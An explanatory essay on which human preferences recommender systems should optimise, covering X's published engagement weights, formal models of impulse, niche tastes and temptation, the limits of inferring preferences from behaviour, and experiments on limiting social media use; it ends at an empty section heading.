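# Which human preferences recommender systems should optimise

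## How recommenders turn behaviour into a ranking objective

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular person. The items may be posts in a social media feed, videos or songs on a streaming service, or products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually needs no query, so it can show people news stories they had no way of knowing existed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces today's systems to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which recommends what people with similar histories have liked.

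Engineers build each recommender to order items so as to maximise some quantity, called its ranking objective. On the large platforms, this objective consists mostly of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Many people think engagement is a poor objective, but replacing it is difficult because the software has to maximise something, and a list of harms to avoid is not enough. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against false news does not determine which true stories to show. Someone therefore has to decide which human preferences the objective should represent, and that decision depends partly on the factual question of how closely people's behaviour follows what they want.

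### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

Social media companies usually keep their ranking code secret (The Standard, *Amusing or addictive?*, 2026). X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception, and its published code shows each step in turning a mass of posts into a feed.

Ranking starts with candidate selection. Twitter's users posted roughly 500 million tweets a day in 2023, according to the company's *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, and no system can examine all of them each time somebody opens the app. A fast first stage therefore gathers a small pool. In X's 2026 code, a component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and another named Phoenix searches the rest of the network for posts that look promising given the viewer's history. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

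A neural network then estimates how likely the viewer is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it, and so on. It makes about sixty predictions per post, a few of which are quantities, such as seconds of viewing, rather than probabilities. None of them predicts "relevance" or how much good the post will do the viewer. The 2023 code followed the same order, and at this step it used a neural network that X calls the heavy ranker.

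The system then has to turn many predictions into one number. Engineers give each action a weight, and the system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the products:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023) copies this formula from Twitter's documentation. xAI, the company behind the current ranking model, described the score in the same terms in May 2026, as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, so the formula has outlived the model it came with.

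Last, the system sorts the posts by score and adjusts the order. In the August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow keep 75 per cent. Another routine moves some slightly lower-scoring posts up so that near-identical posts don't fill the top of the feed. The system keeps fifty posts, removes some after visibility checks, and shows 35 in the feed.

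People set the weights for the probabilities that the network learns from data. A company can tune these weights by experiment, but it still has to decide which outcome the experiment should improve, however much click data it has.

### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, made parts of the ranking code public at the end of March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The company withheld the training data and the trained network, but a documentation file listed the weights on actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile. A separate reading of the code, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, has the same values for likes and replies. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 retweets rather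 than 13.5. That figure probably predates a revision, since Landian News reports that Twitter replaced its original weights.

Take two invented posts. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and the model predicts that the viewer will like it with probability 0.10 and reply with probability 0.01. Post B is a provocative remark about politics, with probabilities of 0.02 for a like and 0.05 for a reply. Ignoring every other action, the 2023 weights give these scores:

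| | Like (weight 0.5) | Reply (weight 13.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.135 | 0.185 |
| Post B | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 | 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.675 | 0.685 |

Post B ranks first by a wide margin, even though the viewer is five times more likely to like post A. If the weight on a like stays at 0.5 and the weight on a reply falls, the two scores are equal when the reply weight reaches 1. Below 1, A ranks first, although nothing about the viewer has changed. Whether B should rank first depends on what a reply means, and people often reply to posts whose values they reject, according to a study covered in NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*.

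The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University welcomed two features of Twitter's 2023 formula. Predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", carried a high weight, which gave users some way to correct their feeds. The formula also appeared to leave out predictions of passive behaviour, such as pausing on a post while scrolling. The institute argued that including them would have amplified trashy material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

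### What X has disclosed since

X has since replaced those weights. In January 2026 it released new code built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok. PPC Land reported that Musk promised a new release every four weeks. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that the new system had dropped almost all hand-written features and learned from engagement patterns. X did not publish the working weights until 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them: a like still counts 0.5 and a repost 1, a reply has fallen to 5, and sharing a post by copying its link counts 20. "Not interested" counts −43.2 and a report −234.

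With the August weights, the invented posts A and B score 0.10 and 0.26, so B still leads, but by a smaller margin. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report B, its score falls by 0.234 to 0.026, well below A's.

The weights in X's code multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has collected. Some readers of the code missed this, divided the weight on a report (234) by the weight on a like (0.5), and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a huge weight the predicted probability of a report would hardly ever move a score. Similarly, a weight of 20 on copied links doesn't show that X's engineers value a copied link forty times as highly as a like. Each weight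 partly corrects for how rare the action is and partly expresses a judgement of its worth, and the published numbers don't show how much each contributes.

X has kept changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from early December 2026, Mick, a user who goes through each release with a chatbot's help, put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72. He also described labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A labelled post would lose the points for the action it fishes for, though he could not confirm that X had switched this on.

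X's formula now also includes passive behaviour. The August code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October Musk announced further models that predict viewing time and retrieve posts that people read to the end. X has not disclosed how much influence these models have. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X also keeps private the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that publishing them would help spammers.

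### Choices as evidence of wants

Ranking by predicted engagement serves users only if what they do is a good guide to what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, trace the idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and class the behavioural data in recommenders as revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes engagement ranking as based on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value.

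Engineers have good reasons to rely on behavioural data. Every post on a screen yields data about all sixty or so actions, including those the viewer did not take, at almost no cost and without interrupting anyone. Surveys interrupt people, and many skip them. Some companies feed survey answers into their rankings, but the answers cover a tiny fraction of the posts that need a score. Behavioural data also predicts behaviour well. Franklin and colleagues write that the industry has widely abandoned systems that include users' own ratings of content because they were less effective at predicting what users did.

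That last reason is weaker than it looks. If engineers judge a signal by how well it predicts clicks, past clicks will tend to beat ratings even where the rating better reflects what the person values. If someone watches gossip videos every night and gives them one star, this kind of test discards the rating, though it is also evidence of what they prefer. The rating isn't necessarily accurate either, since people may not report their preferences honestly and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

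Twitter once offered evidence beyond engagement. On the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow (2019), the company wrote that user surveys as well as its metrics showed greater satisfaction when the best tweets came first. If so, that is a reason to rank tweets, but it doesn't help decide whether a reply should have a weight of 13.5 or 1.

An error at X in November 2026 shows the effect of the assumption. Musk said that X's system had double-counted the time iPhone users spent watching videos, according to Punto Informatico's *Musk si scusa*. The ranking model treated the extra time as a surge of interest in video, and feeds filled with clips that Musk called "video slop", even though what users wanted had not changed.

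### Why people choose what they may not want

Even an accurate record of behaviour can mislead, because people choose with limited attention, time, memory and computing power, a condition called bounded rationality. Herbert Simon, who developed the idea in the 1950s, held that people in this position take the first option that meets a standard they have set, rather than searching for the best one. He called this satisficing. Someone who wants a film on a weekday evening, for example, plays the first one that seems good enough. Logging that film as her favourite kind would overinterpret her choice, especially since titles at the top of the streaming service's list were more likely to be chosen because she saw them first.

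Limited attention makes choices a less reliable guide to preferences, even for a person who would compare options carefully. If a shopper buys a kettle from the first page of results and never notices one on the third page that he would have liked better, his purchase is not evidence that he prefers the first kettle to the second.

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate rewards more weight than one would when planning ahead. Suppose watching another episode adds 3 units of enjoyment tonight and takes away 5 tomorrow through tiredness. In the morning, both effects are in the future, so the viewer weights them equally, gets 3 − 5 = −2, and plans an early night. At eleven o'clock, the enjoyment is immediate and he gives tomorrow's tiredness only half its weight, so he gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and watches. The platform records the completed episode but not his earlier plan.

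A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers with little or no deliberation. The Standard describes a common example, in which a person opens their phone on a break and finds that they have scrolled for an hour. They may have chosen to start, but it is hard to say that they were still choosing to scroll forty minutes later.

Psychologists often label such cases system 1, for fast and impulsive choice, or system 2, for slow and deliberate choice. The same person may tap a headline about a celebrity's divorce in half a second (system 1) and take a week to choose a newspaper subscription (system 2). The labels are a modelling device and don't name separate parts of the brain. Lerman uses them to argue that engagement data lean towards system 1. Fast reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a model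 trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. Her argument is theoretical, and it applies less strongly to some actions than to others. Copying a link and sending it to a friend takes more thought than pausing while scrolling, and a company could account for that when setting its weights.

### Four candidate objectives

A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought. Franklin and colleagues call this an idealised preference, and they list rational reflection, full information, freedom from pressure and enough time among the usual conditions. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. On some theories it is the satisfaction of preferences, while on others it is something else, such as happiness or health. On the latter theories, a feed could give someone everything they want and still leave them worse off.

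A recommender could optimise for what people do, as it does now through a weighted sum of predicted engagement. It could optimise for what they say they want in surveys, ratings and controls, though their answers can be incomplete or distorted. It could optimise for what they would endorse on reflection. That would deal with the late-night episode and the one-star gossip video, but nobody can observe this preference directly, and an engineer who claims to know it may be substituting her own. Or it could optimise for what everyone affected wants. Stray and colleagues include the people who make the content, the platform itself and people who never use it. Their interests can conflict even with what the user would endorse on reflection.

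## Mathematical models of what behaviour reveals

A company that wanted to show people what they would endorse on reflection would still have to learn mostly from clicks and viewing times. Several groups of researchers have built simplified mathematical models of a user and a recommender to find out what the company could infer from such data. The researchers decide what the user in the model wants, so they can compare the recommender's guess with the right answer, which they can't do with real people.

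### A user who stays after losing interest

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make users better off but can observe only how long they stay. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has nearly emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

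The user in the model views items one at a time. Impulse (system 1) and deliberate choice (system 2) both affect whether they go on to the next item. The authors count only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants, which is a philosophical assumption rather than a finding. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the user while they are still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else they could do in the time an item takes.
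- *q* is the probability, after each item, that they are still interested. The authors call it the span of the content.
- *p* is the probability that an item sets off an impulse to view the next one, so that the user carries on without considering whether to leave. The authors call it moreishness.

A session starts with a phase in which the user is interested and gains *v* − *W* per item. They view the first item, then a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Impulse makes no difference in this phase because the user would have carried on anyway.

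Then they lose interest. If the last item did not set off an impulse, they leave at once. Otherwise they view another item, and perhaps another after that, for an expected *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items. These extra items are worth nothing to them, and each one costs *W* in lost time. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

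The user also decides whether to open the app. They make that decision deliberately and know how their visits tend to go, so they stay away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5, the alternative is worth 1, and the user stays interested with probability 0.8. Changing only *p* gives these results:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected utility of a visit | Expected session length |
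|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5 items |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 items |
| 5/7 | 0 | 7.5 items |
| above 5/7 | negative, so the user stays away | 0 |

If a platform made its feed steadily more moreish, sessions would lengthen by half and then the user would stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, sessions are longest exactly where the user gets nothing out of visiting. They think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

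The sudden exit depends on the user correctly judging how a visit will affect them. Someone who underestimated *p* might keep visiting a feed with *p* = 0.8, where the average session is nine items long and leaves them 1.5 worse off.

### Why session length is ambiguous

Suppose the company tests a new ranking on the user with *p* = 0, and the average session lengthens from five items to six. The new feed may hold the user's interest for longer, so that *q* has risen from 0.8 to 5/6 and the user's utility from 2.5 to 3. Alternatively, interest may be unchanged and *p* may have risen from 0 to 0.5, in which case utility has fallen to 1.5. The company sees the same average in both cases. X's formula, which adds points for every predicted second of viewing, would reward either change.

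Knowing the full distribution of session lengths doesn't always help. An observer sees only the total length of the interested and compulsive phases, so in this model swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the probability of any session length. For example, two feeds might both have items worth 3.5, but the first has *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, while the second has *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8. Both feeds have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of six items, but a visit is worth 11.5 to the user on the first and 1 on the second.

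This problem would exist even without a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a charity wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed from the user's activity, it would face the same problem because it would have the same data. Advertising revenue may well make matters worse on real platforms, but without it, platforms still could not tell which sessions were worth having.

More moreishness isn't always bad, either, because content that grips people is often also content they enjoy. Suppose an item's value rises with *p*, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.8*p*, with *q* still at 0.8. Utility then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, where sessions last six items. Up to that point, a company that maximised session length would be helping its users. If it kept going, it would reach *p* ≈ 0.86, with sessions of nearly eleven items and a utility of zero.

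### Which feeds are possible

How much damage a company does by maximising engagement depends on what content it has to choose from. Each possible feed has some combination of *p*, *q* and *v*, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Engineers move the feed around this manifold when they change things they can see, such as the share of sports clips, but they don't see *p*, *q* or *v*. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some manifolds to junk food, where the products that are hardest to stop eating are the least nourishing, and others to salad, where people eat more of what is good for them.

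One of their theorems shows that, leaving ties aside, whenever the most engaging feed differs from the best one for the user, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and items of lower value. The second possibility doesn't require impulse. For example, short instructional videos might have *v* = 4 and *q* = 0.5, and a drawn-out series on the same subject *v* = 1.3 and *q* = 0.9. With *p* = 0 and *W* = 1, people watch two of the short videos and get a value of 6, while they watch ten items of the series and get a value of 3. They watch more of the series because it takes longer to teach them what they want to know, not because they are hooked.

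Another theorem gives conditions under which engagement is a good objective. If no available feed has a *p* above some small number α, and the average value of items always lies within β of some figure *v*₀, then maximising session length costs the user at most

2β × (session length on the best feed) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α).

If α = 0.05, β = 0.02, *v*₀ = 1.5 and the best feed holds people for five items, they can lose at most 0.28 out of a utility of about 2.5. So under this model, ranking by engagement isn't bad in itself. A company that ranks this way is betting that little of its content is moreish and that items are about equally worthwhile. That may be a fair bet for a library of lectures, but it seems a poor one for a feed where anyone can post.

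A design feature can shift *p*, *q* and *v* as well. The parameters of a mixture of content are the weighted averages of its ingredients' parameters. The authors treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness, low value and high span. A company can't tell whether reminders are a good idea until it knows which kind of feed it has. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder with *p* = 0, *v* = 0 and *q* = 1. Adding reminders to the feed in the table with *p* = 5/7 raises the utility of a visit from 0 to 0.14. Adding them to the feed with *p* = 0 lowers utility from 2.5 to 1.9, because they interrupt somebody who was going to leave at the right moment anyway.

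### Data that would separate the cases

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out whether longer sessions are better ones. For example, it could ask a small sample of users, after a session, how happy they were with the time they spent. In the model, if *q* is larger than *p*, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, and if *p* is larger, satisfaction falls beyond some point. The two feeds that produced identical session lengths differ in this way. After a ten-item session, the average user of the first is 19.5 better off and the average user of the second is 1 worse off, so a company could tell the feeds apart with even a rough survey.

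A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the average gap between intended and actual length is *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* directly. The gap would be a bad thing to minimise, though, since a person who never opens the app has no gap. Other warning signs would be a fall in visitors combined with longer sessions among those who remain, and a rise in the number of people who switch on break reminders for themselves.

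Changes to the interface can serve as experiments. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. This inference assumes that autoplay works mainly by denying people a moment to reconsider. The authors acknowledge that a designer has to bring this kind of intuition to the data and can't get it from the data alone.

### When the user makes no mistakes

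Engagement can mislead a recommender even when users don't lack self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a model in which the user always picks the best option on offer, but the recommender still serves them badly.

The recommender shows two items at a time. The user chooses one or does something else, and doing something else has an average value of zero. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone, say 1. Niche items are worth (1 − *f*)/*f* to a small fraction *f* of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value over all users is zero. If *f* is 0.01, for example, niche items are worth 99 to the users who like them. All these values also include a random amount that differs for each item and occasion, so choices vary from round to round. Engagement is the probability that the user picks one of the two recommended items.

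That probability is 84 per cent when two popular items are on offer. If the recommender replaces one of them with a niche item, it falls to 76 per cent for a user who isn't a fan. For a fan it rises to practically 100 per cent, and it can't go any higher however much the fan likes the item. So out of a hundred users, ninety-nine become about nine percentage points less likely to choose something and one becomes about sixteen points more likely. A system that counts choices records a clear loss, because the count doesn't measure the rise in the fan's utility from about 1.9 to 99.

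Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of niche items are rare enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement. They compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item, and stops showing niche items once the user's choices make it unlikely that they are a fan. This second policy doesn't measure utility. How much engagement it loses depends on how much weight the company gives to future rounds. If only the present round counts, engagement is 10.6 per cent lower than when only popular items are shown, and utility is 29.3 per cent higher. If each round counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, engagement is only 0.12 per cent lower and utility is 53.4 per cent higher.

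The loss of engagement shrinks because the recommender learns so fast. A keen fan will almost always choose the niche item, and a user who isn't a fan will pass it over about nine times in ten, so one or two rounds are usually enough to tell them apart. After that, the recommender shows most people only popular items. In further simulations, the recommender did not know how many fans there were. It showed a mixture of niche and popular items for a fixed number of rounds, and then only the type the user had chosen more often. When few people liked niche items, this again lost very little engagement over the long run and greatly increased utility.

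Trying out more kinds of content would do little for a user with poor self-control. It works here because people pick what they like, so their choices are accurate but don't show how much each item meant to them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a company that tried out more content and kept whatever lengthened sessions could end up with the most moreish feed it could find.

The 53 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real service. Under the formula for a fan's utility, niche items add about 1 to the average user's utility no matter how few fans there are. If popular items are worth 3 rather than 1, the long-run gain falls to about 27 per cent. The calculation also adds up utility across people, so one fan's 99 outweighs small losses to everybody else during the trial rounds.

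### Temptation, ratings and the harm of an extra option

How long someone stays is only part of the problem on a service like Netflix, where they also have to pick what to watch. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

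choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ is the weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. The options include whatever else the user could be doing, called the outside option. One author once rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and eventually saw it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was less else to do.

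Take a user with λ = 0.25 whose outside option is scrolling through another app, and these invented scores:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Cat video | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Scrolling elsewhere | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |

If the service recommends the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gains nothing. If it recommends the science show, they watch it and gain 5. If it recommends both the science show and the cat video, they watch the cat video and gain 1. The extra recommendation leaves them 4 worse off, even though nobody made them take it. In this model, an extra option does harm whenever it is tempting enough to be chosen and less enriching than what the user would otherwise have chosen. In most economic models it can't hurt, since people can ignore it. Anwar and colleagues show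 that there is no limit to how bad the result can be.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a related effect when they let the user in their model choose from a menu. If each item has a one-in-ten chance of triggering an impulse, a menu of ten has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one trigger. A longer menu also gives the user better options when choosing deliberately, so the ideal length depends on the content. The menu that maximises engagement is usually longer than the one best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also constructed a case where it is shorter.

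The best recommendation in the model of Anwar and colleagues is the item that gives the user the most enrichment on average, counting what they will get from the outside option if they turn the item down:

P(user picks it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the outside option

What a service should recommend depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. If the user would otherwise be gambling online, it should recommend something engaging and reasonably worthwhile. If the user is a student who should be revising for an exam, it should recommend something dull or nothing at all. A company whose revenue depends on viewing time has no obvious reason to do the latter.

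To use this rule, the service has to estimate two scores it can't observe. It does this by combining choices with ratings. It assumes that a rating is also a mixture of enrichment and temptation but puts more weight on enrichment, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose a rating puts a weight of 0.75 on enrichment. The cat video then has a choice score of 4.75 and a rating of 2.25, and the only values that fit both are an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6. If ratings and choices used the same weights, the two equations would be identical and the ratings would add no information.

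In practice the service doesn't know the weights either, so the paper's program estimates them together with the item scores, adjusting the model to fit the recorded ratings and choices as closely as possible. This also requires information about the options users have outside the app. The method assumes that the choice scores of those options follow a bell curve, and that a short survey can establish how enriching they are on average.

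They tested the method on a thousand simulated users, and it gave them more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. When the service's items were on average more worthwhile than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, because it at least kept people away from something worse. They also tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings, and it again did best. Because MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people turned down, they simulated the choices with their own model. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do. The authors expect the model to suit video services better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

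### Separating what people want from how they err

All three models start with a description of how the user chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such a description, a company can't learn from behaviour both what people want and how they go wrong, however much data it has.

They study inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its actions. They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which specifies how much the agent wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

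Suppose a woman scrolls through her phone every night instead of going to sleep. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To scroll | She does what she wants most |
| To sleep | She does what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She scrolls regardless of what she wants |
| To sleep | She gives too much weight to immediate rewards |

If the first explanation is right, she needs a better feed, and if the last is right, she needs help putting the phone down. Most people would reject the second and third as absurd, but not because of anything they have seen her do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations of the first three kinds can fit everything a person does in every situation, so watching her for longer, or in more settings, will not eliminate them. A helper that acts on the wrong explanation can do serious damage. For any policy it follows,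 some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and finds that this doesn't help identify what a person wants. Absurd explanations are among the shortest, because once a program contains the person's behaviour, adding "she wants whatever she does" takes hardly any more code. A realistic explanation takes much more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, for which person and in which circumstances. The realistic explanation also has a mirror image that is only slightly longer, in which she wants the exact opposite and the way she turns wants into actions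 is reversed to match. The claim about the length of realistic explanations is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proved.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the paper, calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". The choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2024)* makes the same point about software that learns to imitate people, which can work well even when it is based on a wrong model of what they want. A recommender could therefore predict every click correctly using a model that has its users' preferences reversed.

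The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but nobody has to work without them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, will determine the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases (2019)* takes up that approach. It assumes that people perform their tasks well, though perhaps with systematic errors, and tries to learn the errors from data. Without some such assumption, its method might represent people as trying to get the worst possible result.

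The models of recommenders already contain assumptions of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones, and Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so interpreting the answers requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say. That is a much weaker assumption than that the time people spend scrolling is always worthwhile.

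People's errors can even help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer understands the errors. Someone who takes the long way home to avoid a bakery reveals that they like cakes but would rather not eat them. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) compares learners that model a simulated person's bias correctly with those that model it incorrectly, in small decision problems and a driving task.

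### From mechanism to magnitude

An assumption about behaviour must be approximately right to be useful. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification (2024)* examines how far inferred preferences differ from the real ones when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong. The formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues give a rough estimate of this error for feeds. Suppose a company knows that items are worth 1.5 and the alternative is worth 1, and wrongly believes that its users never act on impulse. If *p* is really 0.1, it will overestimate the utility of a visit by about 7 per cent, which hardly matters. If *p* is 0.5, its estimate will be twice the true utility, and if *p* is 5/7, it will assign a utility of 3.75 to a worthless visit.

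So the practical importance of the problem depends on the value of *p*, which the model doesn't supply. The paper's parameters illustrate the mechanism and were not estimated from any platform's records. The 20 per cent rise in session length, from five items to six, could mean either a 20 per cent gain in utility or a 40 per cent loss.

More elaborate simulations have the same limitation. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user a habit-driven and a goal-directed way of learning, and ran every type of user 200 times for 100,000 steps. With a recommender that maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly became compulsive, while users for whom little of it was addictive gradually left the platform. The researchers then added a second module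 that was rewarded when users stayed away from the content and penalised when they used it for too long. This reduced compulsive use, but many users eventually left altogether until the researchers let both modules learn from every interaction. The study did not examine how common each type of user is among real people, and the paper lists synthetic data and simplified users among its limitations.

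Even so, these models settle some arguments. They show that ranking by engagement is safe only if *p* is low, even on a platform with no interest in profit. They also show that weak willpower doesn't explain every failure, since ranking can fail fans of niche items, who never make a mistake. But a model can't measure how often people stay on a platform after they have stopped enjoying themselves. To find that out, researchers have to ask users or run experiments.

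## Experiments on self-control, habit and inattention

Economists have tried to measure how far people's phone use departs from their own wishes. They have paid people to cut down, given them tools to restrict themselves, and asked what they would charge to give up an account. These methods let researchers compare what a person does in the moment with what the same person chooses in advance, a comparison that a platform's records don't allow.

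### Payments and limits on phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) followed 1,933 American adults with Android phones between March and July 2020. Every five seconds, an app on each phone recorded which program was open. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the six combined.

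A random quarter of participants earned a bonus of $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. This works out at $2.50 per hour avoided. Separately, a random 60 per cent got a function that let them set a daily time limit for any app, starting the next day. Some could get past a limit immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't get past it at all.

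While the bonus lasted, it reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who had not, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Because the effect outlasted the payments, Allcott and colleagues take it as evidence of habit, meaning that using an app more today makes people want it more later.

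The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, even though nobody paid people to set them. At the end, 78 per cent still had limits low enough to restrict their usual use. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting function for three weeks.

Habit alone can't explain why people would restrict themselves. A woman who plays the piano every evening because she played the evening before has a reason to lock the lid only if she expects that, once she sits down, she will play for longer than she thinks she should. The experiment therefore measures habit by the effect that outlasts the bonus, and self-control problems by the effect of the limits.

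### From 16 per cent to 31 per cent

To estimate how much social media use is due to self-control problems in the long run, Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model. In the model, people act as if each hour of use were worth some extra amount, γ, that they would not have counted when planning ahead. The bonus shows how strongly use responds to money. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, so a reduction of one hour would take a price of about $2.68. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which gives:

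γ = 2.68 × (24.3 ÷ 60) ≈ $1.09 per hour

A tax of $1.09 an hour would therefore bring people's use down to the level they would have chosen in advance.

Habit then amplifies the effect. According to the estimates, an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period leads to 0.34 extra minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after. If daily use stays permanently higher, habit accounts for about 0.49 minutes of every extra minute. Removing temptation would therefore have a long-run effect of:

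reduction = 24.3 + 0.49 × reduction ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31 per cent of the 153 minutes people spent on the apps.

Unlike the measured 16 per cent, the 31 per cent depends on the model. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. The authors suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. On the other hand, 31 per cent may be too low, because they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and most of their alternative calculations gave larger figures.

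The effect of temptation also varies widely between people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that it adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 26 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Before the experiment, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount. The average participant wanted to spend 22 per cent less time on Facebook, no less on email or maps, and slightly more on podcasts.

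A ranking objective that rewards viewing time therefore rewards some use that people would have ruled out in advance, and the amount varies greatly by person and by app. Habit also makes the problem hard to see in a short test. These estimates imply that a company testing a more tempting feed for three weeks would see only about half of the eventual rise in use. It could easily mistake the rest for growing loyalty.

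### What people know about their own habits

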